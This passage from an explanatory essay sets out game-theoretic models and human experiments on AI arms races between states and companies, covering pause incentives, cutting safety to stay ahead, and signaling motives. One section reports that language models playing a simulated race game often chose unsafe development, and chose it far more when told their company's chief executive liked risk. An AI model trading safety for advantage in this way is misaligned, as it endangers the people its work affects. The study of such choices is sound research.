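Here the rival's chance is its probability of winning if both pause, σ measures technological uncertainty, and e is about 2.718. If the rival is racing, the term in brackets becomes e^(0.15/σ) − 1, and the winner's advantage is multiplied by 0.85.

In a winner-takes-all contest between two equal states, let σ be their uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. When σ is 0.1, each state prefers to join a mutual pause if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. It prefers to pause while its rival races only if that ratio is at least 8.9. Between these thresholds the game is a Stag Hunt, in which each state prefers to do whatever the other does. Reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ instead lowers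 them to 0.8 and 2.2, because a small increase in speed helps a state less when it is more uncertain.

The 1.6 isn't directly comparable to Papenhausen's figure, which would be 5.7 for a 15% risk and looks far harder to reach. In Papenhausen's model zero is the world as it is now, while here it is a safe but total defeat. Restraint is also worth more in this model, because a state that pauses keeps a 50% chance of a safe win, and one that races alone only raises its chance to 82%.

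The two states behave differently when one is ahead. The next table shows how severe a potential catastrophe must be for each state to pause when the lead is 0.2, slightly more than the trailing state can gain by racing.

| | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal states** | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| **Leader** | At any cost | 1.4 |
| **State that is behind** | 3.6 | 16.4 |

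If both states put the cost at 2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the laggard races. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. The laggard starts because racing raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The leader doesn't follow because it will probably win anyway, and racing would add a danger of its own. This result assumes that a careful winner is safe even if the loser was careless. In the RAND model, the cost falls on both countries as soon as either accelerates, so being careful doesn't protect a country whose rival accelerates.

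None of this shows that a moratorium is likely. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a companion essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, says that current investment and rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more benefit than harm from racing. It claims only that a moratorium need not go against a state's interests. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a similar position from a more pessimistic starting point. In its first model, the United States and China face a Prisoner's Dilemma and end up sabotaging each other. New weapons and the possibility of preemptive strikes make matters worse, but adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation.

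### When the race has already begun

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2026) concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on whether rivals deploy AGI. In Tan's model, two states each choose whether to deploy first or be second, and whichever goes first, both suffer equally if the system goes wrong.

As before, the prize is 10 and there is a 20% chance of a catastrophe, which is a loss of 90. This example also assumes that deploying reduces a state's result by 1 and that the loser gets no share of the prize. The state that deploys first can expect 8 − 18 − 1, or −11, and the state that comes second can expect −18. Deploying is better by 7, although the expected result is terrible. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, the results would be −173 and −180, and deploying would still be better by 7 because both states face the same expected loss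 from the catastrophe.

In this example, deploying first is better than coming second if the prize is worth more than 1.25, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only if the prize is worth more than 23.75. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", because a state in it will deploy even though it expects a net loss. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger. If the catastrophe caused a loss of 900, the upper limit would rise to about 226, while the lower limit would still be 1.25. Somebody who counted both states' losses would require a prize worth more than 46.25 in the original example.

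Much of the apparent contradiction between this result and the earlier models comes from what the players can still choose. Tan explains that Abraham and colleagues model the situation before a race begins, while Tan models one in which the rival is already accelerating. In Papenhausen's terms, Tan compares winning with losing and leaves out the option in which nobody builds anything. The catastrophe also cancels out of the incentive to match a rival in Papenhausen's model and the RAND model, so in all three models a worse catastrophe doesn't deter a player from following. The models differ on whether mutual restraint is still possible, and a catastrophe can act as a deterrent when it is.

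Suppose a serious accident persuades two governments that the risk of catastrophe is 20% rather than 5%. On Papenhausen's numbers, this turns a Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt, and an agreement becomes possible. Tan expects such warnings to fail, because the winner would still take everything. In Tan's comparison, the higher risk would only reduce the advantage of deploying first from 8.5 to 7.

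Tan's view is most convincing for the last days of a race, when both sides have a system ready and each expects the other to use it at any moment. It is less convincing for a race with years to go. On Tan's own assumptions, the chance of a safe deployment rises with time spent on safety research, so both states would gain by waiting if each could count on the other to wait. Tan accepts that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from deploying would again weigh the catastrophe in the ordinary way.

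The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whoever wins. If a developer thinks its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it has another reason to deploy first: doing so would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth 9 if a catastrophe means a loss of 90. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the catastrophe, so the people most worried about AI could be the most eager to win. Tan gives Amodei, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as examples of people who have justified racing by saying they pay more attention to safety than their rivals, though they can't all be right about being the safest.

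Under the same formula, restraint can be the better choice. If the developer thought its rival's system had a 90% chance of being safe, the premium would be −9. Deploying first would then leave the developer 2 worse off than coming second, so it should let the rival win. A larger catastrophe would strengthen that conclusion.

### Cutting safety to stay ahead

In the models so far, a player either races or holds back. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team instead chooses how careful to be, on a scale from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, which is its capability minus its safety level, builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is its probability of avoiding a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its enmity if another team wins safely. A team with an enmity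 of 0 doesn't mind who wins safely, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead. To overtake the leader, the second team has to make its safety level lower than the leader's by at least the size of the lead. If it does, its payoff is roughly:

leader's safety − lead

If it lets the leader win, its payoff is:

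(1 − enmity) × leader's safety

Overtaking is therefore not worthwhile as long as enmity × leader's safety is no greater than the lead. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake, so it chooses:

leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

For a lead of 0.2, the results are:

| Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
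| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

In the middle row, the second team could win only by cutting its own safety to 0.3, for a payoff of 0.3. Losing gives it the same payoff (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3), so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were more careful, the second team could win at a safety level high enough to make overtaking worthwhile. The leader always wins in this version of the model, but it still takes a 50% risk of disaster to keep its rival from overtaking.

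The danger depends heavily on how close the teams are. If each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% at an enmity of 1 and 35% at an enmity of 0.4. With five teams and an enmity of 1, the chance is 83%, since the top two are likely to be closer together. Armstrong and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that ignorance lowers the risk. If there are two teams and neither knows its own capability or the other's, the chance of disaster is 50% at an enmity of 1 and zero at an enmity of 0.4. A team that doesn't know it is in a close race can't cut its precautions in response.

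Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply the model to companies in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. In their version, an enmity of 0.4 means that another firm's victory is 40% as bad as a disaster. They suggest that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because being first brings little advantage, or because the disaster would damage an economy the firm depends on.

Papenhausen's payoffs show how enmity combines the two motives. On Armstrong and colleagues' scale, enmity is the difference between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and catastrophe, or (W − L)/(W − D). With Papenhausen's payoffs of W = 10, L = −10 and D = −90, enmity is 20/100, or 0.2. It rises to 0.6 if defeat alone becomes worse (L = −50) or if the prize alone becomes larger (W = 110). In both cases, a leader with a lead of 0.2 cuts its safety from 1 to 0.33.

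The developer that fears a terrible defeat and the one that wants a larger prize therefore take the same risks once they are racing, but they would not both have started the race. At a 20% risk of catastrophe, the fearful developer has a starting incentive of −10, so it would prefer that nobody raced, as long as it could trust its rival to keep holding back. The developer with the larger prize has a starting incentive of 70, so it would race even if its rival had verifiably stopped for good.

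## When neither side knows why the other is racing

In most of the models so far, each developer knows what the other wants. In practice, developers have to guess, and a wrong guess can start a race even when both would rather hold back. Scholars of international relations have studied this problem since the early Cold War. Most of their examples concern states and weapons, but the game theory applies to companies too.

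### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which states that try to protect themselves make each other less safe. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) contrasts this with a homeowner putting bars on the windows, which worries only burglars. Britain before the First World War needed a navy big enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that big could also cut off Germany's trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

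Jervis also quotes a 1903 British army memo by W. G. Nicholson about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Nicholson expected a British railway to bring a "defensive advantage" and a Russian one an "offensive advantage". If both countries built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a lot of money for nothing. He still concluded that Britain should build. He had compared T, S and P but left out R, the case in which neither country built.

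### Fearful rivals and greedy rivals

Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, describes two ways misjudging a rival can lead to war. In the spiral model, both sides are afraid. Each mistakes the other's precautions for aggression and responds with threats, which seem to confirm the other's fears. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and underestimates how hard its rivals will fight, perhaps because it takes their offers of compromise for weakness. Jervis says the heated argument between supporters of the two models is mostly about what a particular state wants, not about how states behave in general.

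Charles Glaser, another political scientist, distinguishes security-seeking states from greedy ones. A security seeker takes risks only when it feels unsafe, while a greedy state wants to expand for reasons other than security. A security seeker might have the Stag Hunt payoffs used earlier (R = 3, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0), and a greedy state might have the same payoffs except that T is 5. Both would then race against a rival that is racing, but only the greedy state would race against one that is holding back.

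Now suppose a security seeker publicly commits to holding back. If its rival is also a security seeker, the rival will hold back too, and both will get 3. A greedy rival will race and leave the security seeker with 0. The security seeker would have got 1 by racing against either kind of rival, so reassurance does better on average if the rival has more than a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker.

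Threats work better on a greedy rival than on a frightened one. If the restrained state could credibly threaten to take 2.5 from a rival that raced alone, a greedy rival's payoff from doing so (T) would fall to 2.5, and it would do better to hold back. But a frightened rival might mistake preparations to punish it for preparations to attack. With these payoffs, it would race once it thought an attack more likely than not.

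A show of strength doesn't always provoke a frightened rival, though. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that aggression encourages more aggression when conflict does the players little harm and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise it makes the other side more likely to hold back, as in the game of Chicken. *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* adds that only moderate players respond, since others are hostile enough to fight, or peaceful enough not to, whatever they expect the other side to do.

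Jervis (2001) points out in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that whether a rival seems greedy or afraid can depend on how far back we trace its motives. Nikita Khrushchev apparently put missiles in Cuba partly to increase the pressure on West Berlin, which looks greedy. But he probably wanted to press the West there because he feared a nuclear-armed West Germany and the collapse of East Germany. Similarly, a company that seeks revenue could look greedy even if it wants the money to keep a reckless rival from winning.

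Jervis thinks that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it. Leaders who know that their own intentions are peaceful tend to assume the other side knows it too, so they take its alarm as proof of bad intentions. Richard Perle, later an American assistant secretary of defense, argued that a country in doubt about Soviet intentions should build up its arms, because at worst it would waste some money. He ignored what a frightened Soviet Union might do in response. Many in Britain made the opposite mistake. They thought that the First World War had been a needless spiral, and they treated Hitler as if he had only limited grievances.

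### How a few aggressive players can make everyone race

Baliga and Sjöström (2004) show in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that even a small chance of meeting an aggressive rival can make everyone race. In their model, two players decide at the same time whether to buy new weapons. Arming costs c, which varies between players, and each player knows only its own cost. A player loses d if it is unarmed and its rival is armed, and gains µ by arming when its rival does not. Players with a c below µ always arm. If µ is tiny, any other player arms when it believes the chance of its rival arming is above about c/d, its critical belief.

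Suppose players fall into ten equal groups with different critical beliefs, and players don't know which group their rival belongs to. Group 1 always races.

| Group | Races if it expects the share of racers to be above | Share of players in lower-numbered groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Always races | 0% |
| 2 | 5% | 10% |
| 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 4 | 25% | 30% |
| … | … | … |
| 10 | 85% | 90% |

Group 2 knows that at least 10% of players will race, which is above its limit of 5%, so it races. That brings the share to 20%, which is enough for group 3. This continues up to group 10, which races because it expects at least 90% of players to race. If players are paired at random, 81% of pairs include no one from group 1. Both players in those pairs race, although both would have preferred that neither did.

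If group 2's critical belief rises from 5% to 15%, the 10% of players in group 1 are no longer enough to make group 2 or any other group race, so the race can stop at one group in ten. But all the players would still race if they expected everyone to, because every group's critical belief is below 100%.

Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone must race if, for every cost c, the share of players with lower costs is at least c/d. They call this the multiplier condition. It fails when players who are almost aggressive are rare, as in the changed example. If group 1 made up less than 5% of players in the original example, it couldn't make group 2 race. But costs vary continuously in their model, so some players are always almost aggressive. If the multiplier condition holds, any number of aggressive players, however small, is enough to make everyone race.

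Jervis warned that leaders who don't understand the security dilemma make it worse, but no player in this example misunderstands it. Glaser, in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, likewise calls the dilemma the rational foundation of the spiral model. Better reasoning alone therefore won't stop this kind of race, though better information might. Suppose everyone knows that one player comes from group 5, which has a critical belief of 35%. That player can hold back if it expects only group 1 to race against it, and a rival from any other group can then hold back too. The two sides can therefore avoid a race even if only one of them makes its motives plain.

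Baliga and Sjöström find that talking can help players avoid a race if aggressive players are rare, even though every player wants its rival to hold back and so has a reason to sound peaceful. In the original example, suppose that players in group 2 call themselves hawks and all the others, including group 1, call themselves doves. When two hawks meet, both hold back. When a hawk meets a dove, both race. When two doves meet, only members of group 1 race. The other doves can risk holding back because only one dove in nine (11%) comes from group 1, below group 3's limit of 15%.

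Players in group 2 are willing to call themselves hawks because they would race against a supposed dove anyway, and the label keeps them from racing against each other. If the advantage of arming alone is tiny, this arrangement cuts the chance that both players race from 100% to 19%. But players could also ignore what everyone says, and then they would all race as before.

### Signals that a greedy rival would not send

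The political scientist Andrew Kydd proposed that a state show its motives through actions that a greedy state would lose too much by copying. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, explain and test his model, in which two states interact twice. A security seeker gets 2 if both states hold back and 1 if it races while the other holds back. For a greedy state, these payoffs are reversed. Either type gets 0 if both race and −1 if it holds back while the other races. Both types therefore lose equally by holding back against a rival that races, but only the greedy state gives up a larger payoff by holding back when its rival does too.

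Suppose that each state thinks there is a 25% chance that the other is a security seeker, and that the payoffs in the first round are three-quarters of those in the second. If holding back in the first round earns a state the trust of security seekers in the second, the expected payoffs over both rounds are:

| | Holds back in the first round | Races in the first round |
|---|---|---|
| **Security seeker** | 0.31 | 0.19 |
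| **Greedy state** | 0.13 | 0.38 |

A security seeker therefore holds back and a greedy state races, so each learns what the other is. If the first round mattered only a quarter as much as the second, a greedy state would hold back too, to take advantage of the other's trust later. If it mattered twice as much, a security seeker wouldn't risk holding back. Kydd's main result is that some level of stakes always leads the two types to act differently, however little the states trust each other at first. But the range can be narrow. With 25% trust, the first round must matter between 50% and 100% as much as the second, and with 10% trust, between 20% and 25% as much. States that can't measure the stakes precisely could easily miss that range.

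Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 people, mostly undergraduates, who played for money. Security seekers made up fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the first round when it was worth a fifth of the second, and nearly 85% when it was worth twice as much as the second. As the model implies, pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were neither very low nor very high, but they cooperated much less than it predicts. When players started with only a one-in-three chance of meeting a security seeker, these pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Governments may behave differently from students, but Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions that favored cooperation.

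The same standard applies to companies. Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model for research, for example, but its rivals can learn something about its motives from this only if a company racing for gains would lose too much by doing the same.

### Misjudging a rival's capability

A developer can also be wrong about how capable its rival is. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) cites earlier research in which a player that overestimates its rival puts too much into capability and increases the risk of disaster. American officials overestimated Soviet missile strength in this way during the "missile gap" of the 1950s. The paper also cites a model in which players who are behind try harder if they don't know they are behind.

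These results suggest that developers should reveal their capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance lowers the risk suggests the opposite, but in their model even a slightly higher score guarantees victory. Emery and colleagues show that whether ignorance lowers the risk depends on how decisive a small lead is.

Suppose two equal teams take full precautions, and each considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Each has a 50% chance of winning, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If a team could guarantee victory by cutting its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its payoff would rise to 0.9. If the same cut only raised its chance of winning to 55%, its payoff would fall to 0.55 × 0.9 = 0.495, and it would do better to remain careful.

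In Emery and colleagues' model, revealing teams' capabilities makes those that are far apart compete less and those that are close together take more risks. When small leads are decisive, the extra danger from close races can outweigh the benefit. When winning depends more on luck, revealing capabilities is often safer, because most teams can see that cutting corners would barely improve their chances. Teams that don't know where they stand keep taking risks.

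Emery and colleagues think that luck matters a lot in AI, since developers can make progress through more computing power or through various improvements in algorithms. A slight lead might be more decisive near the end of a race, when there is less time for luck to change the order. They also find that the race is more dangerous if the loser's system can cause a disaster. Losers tend to be the teams that cut the most corners, and each team has less reason to be careful when safety also depends on the other team.

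### If intentions change after the race

A costly signal shows what a rival wants now, but to be reassured, a developer also needs to know what the rival will want after it has won. Jervis points out that leaders can change their minds or lose power to successors who want something else. Such a change would be more dangerous if the rival had a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody could resist it. Sebastian Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* goes further than Jervis, arguing that great powers can rarely, if ever, be confident that their rivals have good intentions even in the present. In *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?* (2015), Glaser, Kydd and two other scholars had disputed Rosato's earlier work.

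In Kydd's model, a security seeker may be certain that its rival is also a security seeker today, but think the rival might become greedy before the second round. With the payoffs above, it should still hold back unless the chance of this is more than 50%. If defeat meant a loss of 9 instead of 1, a chance of just over 10% would be enough to make it race.

Jervis accepts that no inspection can guarantee future intentions, but he argues that inspection can give warning of a change and that states can break a large deal into small steps. If the two states split the second round into ten equal steps, a state that stopped cooperating as soon as its rival cheated would lose 0.9 instead of 9. The rival would also lose whatever it stood to gain from the remaining steps.

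Small steps work only if a state can survive being cheated once. Jervis gives the example of the American argument over whether to rush the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash program thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be disastrous. With AI, small steps offer little protection if a rival could gain an irreversible lead between inspections.

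Good information about motives may not be enough either. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up any chance to expand in return for safety, but nothing can make both safe. For example, two states may each feel secure only with a larger army than the other. Two governments that each felt safe only if they led in AI would have the same problem, even if each knew that the other was acting only out of fear.

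## What experiments show about greed and fear

In a laboratory, an experimenter can raise one incentive to race without changing the other. In most experiments on greed and fear, people play a Prisoner's Dilemma, or a similar game, for money. Cooperating corresponds to holding back, and defecting to racing. Raising T increases greed (T − R), and lowering S increases fear (P − S).

### Taking away one motive at a time

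*Organizing Groups for Collective Action* (Dawes, Orbell and colleagues, 1986) studied groups whose members could each give money to a joint effort that might fail. A member might refuse for fear of wasting the money, or in the hope of benefiting from what others gave. A money-back guarantee removed the fear by returning contributions if the effort failed. A "fair share" rule removed the temptation to let others pay by making everyone contribute if the effort succeeded.

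Suppose, for illustration, that each member starts with $5 and that everyone receives $10 if enough members contribute. Each member then ends up with:

| | Contributes, effort succeeds | Contributes, effort fails | Refuses, effort succeeds | Refuses, effort fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary dilemma** | $10 | $0 | $15 | $5 |
| **Money-back guarantee** | $10 | $5 | $15 | $5 |
| **Fair share** | $10 | $0 | $10 | $5 |

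Dawes and colleagues ran the comparison three times. The guarantee did no better than the ordinary dilemma, while the fair-share rule significantly increased contributions. Dawes and colleagues had expected this result because a guarantee makes people more confident that others will contribute, which makes it more tempting to keep their own $5. Under the fair-share rule, someone who is confident that others will contribute has no reason left to refuse. Participants' expectations of each other gave this explanation some support, though not enough to account for the whole result. The guarantee may therefore have relieved people's fear and left them free to act on their greed, so the result does not show that people are greedy rather than afraid.

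Guarantees can work in other settings, such as fundraising. For *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (2002), List and Lucking-Reiley asked 3,000 households to give to a university campaign. A refund policy increased donations, and announcing that the campaign already had 67% of its target, instead of 10%, increased donations nearly sixfold.

### Varying the payoffs

*Cooperation in PD Games* (Ahn, Ostrom and colleagues, 2001) used four one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas, in which two players each choose once, with T and S set high or low and R and P kept fixed. Both greed and fear helped predict who would defect. Greed had the larger effect, according to a review of the evidence, *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Participants had already played a game in which both players did best by coordinating.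 Those who had managed to coordinate were more likely to cooperate afterwards, especially if they had played that game repeatedly with the same person.

Mantilla (2012), in *Redistributive Inequality in Cooperation Dilemmas*, found that fear mattered more. The experiment involved 204 students in Bogotá, most of whom played ten rounds of each of three games. The payoffs are in Colombian pesos, and the last two columns give the share of choices that were cooperative:

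| Game | R | T | P | S | T − R | P − S | New opponent each round | Same opponent throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 800 | 900 | 600 | 500 | 100 | 100 | 20% | 71% |
| **Greed game** | 800 | 1,300 | 600 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 15% | 55% |
| **Fear game** | 800 | 900 | 600 | 100 | 100 | 500 | 7% | 57% |

When opponents kept changing, the extra fear cut cooperation by about 13 percentage points and the extra greed by only about 5. With the same opponent throughout, both cut cooperation by about the same amount. Defecting in the greed game was not always greedy, because two players who took turns defecting would average 900 pesos a round, more than the 800 from steady cooperation. Few pairs managed this, even when they played the greed game for 30 rounds.

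The largest collection of evidence also seemed to point to fear. *Risk and Temptation*, a 2018 study by the economist Friederike Mengel, gathered results from 96 games played by more than 3,500 people in six countries. In a blog post for the LSE, Mengel reported that people who meet only once cooperate when the risk of exploitation is low, and that the size of the temptation matters little. In the British game show *Golden Balls*, for example, two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. If one steals, the other gets nothing either way, so P − S is zero. Finalists cooperated surprisingly often, even though the temptation to steal is large. Mengel concluded that policymakers would probably do better to reduce the risk of cooperating than the temptation to defect.

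Gächter and colleagues reanalyzed 73 of Mengel's games and found that the result depended on which ones they included. In some, P equaled S, as it does in *Golden Balls*, and in two S was higher than P, so these were not strict Prisoner's Dilemmas. In others, the players' combined payoff was at least as high when one exploited the other as when both cooperated. Excluding all these games left 36, in which neither fear nor greed had a clear effect. That is a small sample, so fear could still matter, but the evidence for it is weaker than Mengel's summary suggests.

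Gächter and colleagues then ran their own experiments with a total of 1,993 people. The two main ones used eight games. R was always 500, T was 600 or 800, P was 200 or 400, and S varied so that they could change fear, greed and the gain from mutual cooperation independently. They measured each as a proportion of a payoff: fear as (P − S)/P, greed as (T − R)/T, and the gain from cooperation as (R − P)/R. Some participants played all eight games without learning the results until the end, and others played only one. The table shows average cooperation as each measure goes from low to high:

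| | Students, eight games each | Online workers, eight games each | Online workers, one game each |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fear** | 38% → 36% | 50% → 48% | 56% → 55% |
| **Greed** | 41% → 33% | 54% → 44% | 56% → 55% |
| **Gain from cooperation** | 32% → 42% | 46% → 52% | 52% → 59% |

Fear had no significant effect in any of the three groups, and greed mattered only to people who played several games. The gain from mutual cooperation mattered in all three. In terms of an AI race, people held back more when both sides racing would leave them much worse off than both holding back. Some of this effect could be fear, because raising P (the payoff when both race) also doubled the absolute difference between P and S (the payoff for holding back while the other side races). But changing S alone made little difference.

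### Why the answers differ

The experiments disagree partly because they changed the payoffs by different amounts. Mantilla multiplied both the greed incentive (T − R) and the fear incentive (P − S) by five. In Gächter and colleagues' games, T − R tripled, but P − S rose by less than two-thirds when only S changed. Their comparison of greed with fear is therefore not quite even, and their results can't rule out that people would react strongly to a much larger threat.

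Having another game to compare also affects how people play. In Mantilla's first ten rounds, before anyone had changed games, players with a fixed opponent cooperated about equally in the Prisoner's Dilemma (52%) and in the other two games combined (53%). Large differences appeared only later. Gächter and colleagues found a similar contrast between participants who saw eight games and those who saw one. People may react more to a change in temptation than to its level.

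The difference between strangers and partners probably matters most for an AI race. Mantilla points out that once two partners expect each other to cooperate, they give little weight to the sucker's payoff but are still tempted to cheat. Fear should therefore make it hard to start cooperating, and greed should make it hard to continue. The results fit the prediction about fear. Cooperation in the fear game was 7% between strangers and 57% between partners, and partners in that game relied especially heavily on whether the other had cooperated in the previous round.

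Fear can also depend on the other player's greed. An earlier study by Simpson tested whether men defect out of greed and women out of fear, using a separate game for each motive, and found support only for the claim about greed. *Nothing to Fear but Fear Itself* argues that the fear game contained no real risk of exploitation. If a partner has nothing to gain by defecting, a player needn't fear being the only one to cooperate, however bad that outcome would be. The paper's experiments created a real risk by giving the two players different payoffs, and the results supported the claim about fear. Participants' expectations of their partners helped explain the difference between men and women.

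Gächter and colleagues asked students how likely the other player was to cooperate. Students whose estimate was 10 percentage points higher were about 6 percentage points more likely to cooperate. Somebody who cared only about money would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma whatever they expected the other player to do, so many students seem to have treated the game more like a Stag Hunt. Higher temptation also made students less confident that the other player would cooperate, and this drop in confidence accounted for about a fifth of temptation's effect on cooperation. That estimate assumes that nothing else affected both their confidence and their choices. If it is roughly right, some of what experimenters measure as greed is fear that the other player will give in to temptation.

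### When the players are groups

Companies and governments make decisions in groups, and groups tend to be less trusting than individuals. In *Beyond the Group Mind*, Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues reviewed 130 comparisons of groups and individuals. They found that groups generally compete with each other more than individuals do, and attributed this to both greater fear and greater greed.

Cooper and Kagel (2019), in *Infinitely Repeated Prisoner Dilemma Games*, had university students play either alone or in teams of two. After each round there was a 90% chance of another with the same opponent, and when a match ended, the players started again with somebody else. Cooper and Kagel also compared their results with an earlier experiment by Kagel and McGee, in which every match lasted exactly ten rounds. The table shows how often both sides cooperated in the opening round of a match:

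| | First match | Last match compared |
|---|---|---|
| **Individuals, open-ended matches** | 19% | 37% |
| **Teams, open-ended matches** | 10% | 55% |
| **Individuals, ten-round matches** | 46% | 39% |
| **Teams, ten-round matches** | 12% | 52% |

Teammates had to agree on each choice through a chat window, so Cooper and Kagel could read their reasons. Most teams that defected at first were afraid of getting the sucker's payoff. A minority looked only at the higher immediate payoff from defecting. The chats are more direct evidence of motive than the choices alone, since both kinds of team defected.

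The teams' caution faded with practice, and they came to cooperate more often than individuals. Cooper and Kagel found no team that moved from a more cooperative strategy to always defecting. Many of the psychological experiments on groups include only one or two long matches, which may be why groups compete so much more in them. But a first match may be the better comparison for two governments that have never negotiated over AI.

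### Simulated AI races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han report on a game that looks more like a technology race. About 340 people, recruited online, played in pairs as competing companies. In each round, a player could develop safely and move one step, or develop unsafely, move one and a half steps and earn more points. After the fifth round, the race had a 20% chance of ending each round. When it ended, the player in front won 100 points but could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

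Domingos and Han predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no significant difference. Players took more risks when the maximum was 10%. People's willingness to gamble in a separate test didn't predict their choices.

When Domingos and Han explored the data further, they found that the opponent's last move was the best predictor of what a player did next. The odds of an unsafe choice were more than twice as high if the opponent had just been unsafe. When they allowed for some pairs being more reckless overall, the association was weaker and no longer clearly different from zero.

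The evidence that falling behind makes people reckless is weaker than the title implies. When both players had just been safe, the one further ahead was less likely to be unsafe in the next round, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Among players who had just been unsafe, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to be unsafe again.

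The experiment also can't separate greed from fear. With the payoffs given earlier (R = 1, T = 2.4, P = 2 and S = 0.6), greed (T − R) and fear (P − S) are both 1.4 in every round. An unsafe rival lowers a player's score by only 0.4 points a round, and the loser keeps the points it has earned and can't suffer a setback, so losing mostly means missing the 100-point prize. A player who speeds up after falling behind could therefore just want the prize, and has no reason to fear what the winner will do with it.

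Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse*. Over the first five rounds, people chose unsafe development 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but its opponent's last move did little to predict its choices, whereas for people it was the best predictor.

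These differences are hard to interpret as motives. Telling a model that its company's chief executive was very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points. Pham and colleagues also tested whether one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could follow the game. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but only 22% of those that required updating the state of the race. This model is small and older than the seven that played the game, so they may have understood more. Even so, a plausible sequence of moves doesn't show that a model was weighing the prize against the threat.

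Role-playing exercises include more of the politics but don't specify exact payoffs. In Intelligence Rising, players represent governments and technology companies competing to develop transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) presents the three lead facilitators' observations from 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. Companies generally raced, and often stressed safety to governments while giving it lower priority internally. They usually ended up in blocs with their own governments. Players frequently stole each other's model weights or algorithmic secrets, and deception was common even after agreements to slow down.

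Fear was clearest near the end of these games. The losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI, which makes little sense if it has lost only revenue. The facilitators came to think that a good outcome depended critically on an agreement protecting the autonomy of both democratic and nondemocratic governments. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially under an agreement that kept Western states autonomous. Such an agreement would make losing less frightening while leaving the winner with much of its gains.

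The exercise is more useful for suggesting how a race could go wrong than for estimating how likely that is. Its designers built it around race conditions, partly to teach people about catastrophic risks from AI, and no comparison group played without those conditions. The findings are the facilitators' own reflections, although an independent specialist led the process of collecting them.

### What small games can say about companies and states

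The laboratory experiments show how people respond to payoffs chosen by an experimenter, so they can't establish what the payoffs are in AI. If the students in Mantilla's experiment react strongly to a fivefold increase in P − S, it is reasonable to expect a government to react to a large threat too, but the experiment doesn't measure how large the threat from a rival's AI would be.

The direction of an effect probably carries over better than its size. Gächter and colleagues' online workers cooperated in 49% of their games and the students in 37%, but both groups cooperated less when temptation rose and more when mutual cooperation paid better. On average, the online workers who played a single game earned about $3, participants in Bogotá $11 (more than a day's minimum wage in Colombia) and those in Cooper and Kagel's experiment $45. Gächter and colleagues cite research on similar games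 in which higher stakes made little difference. But in all these experiments, participants who were exploited only earned less that day. A state that expects a rival to dominate it, or a company that expects to go bankrupt, faces a different kind of loss and could be much more sensitive to fear than these participants were.

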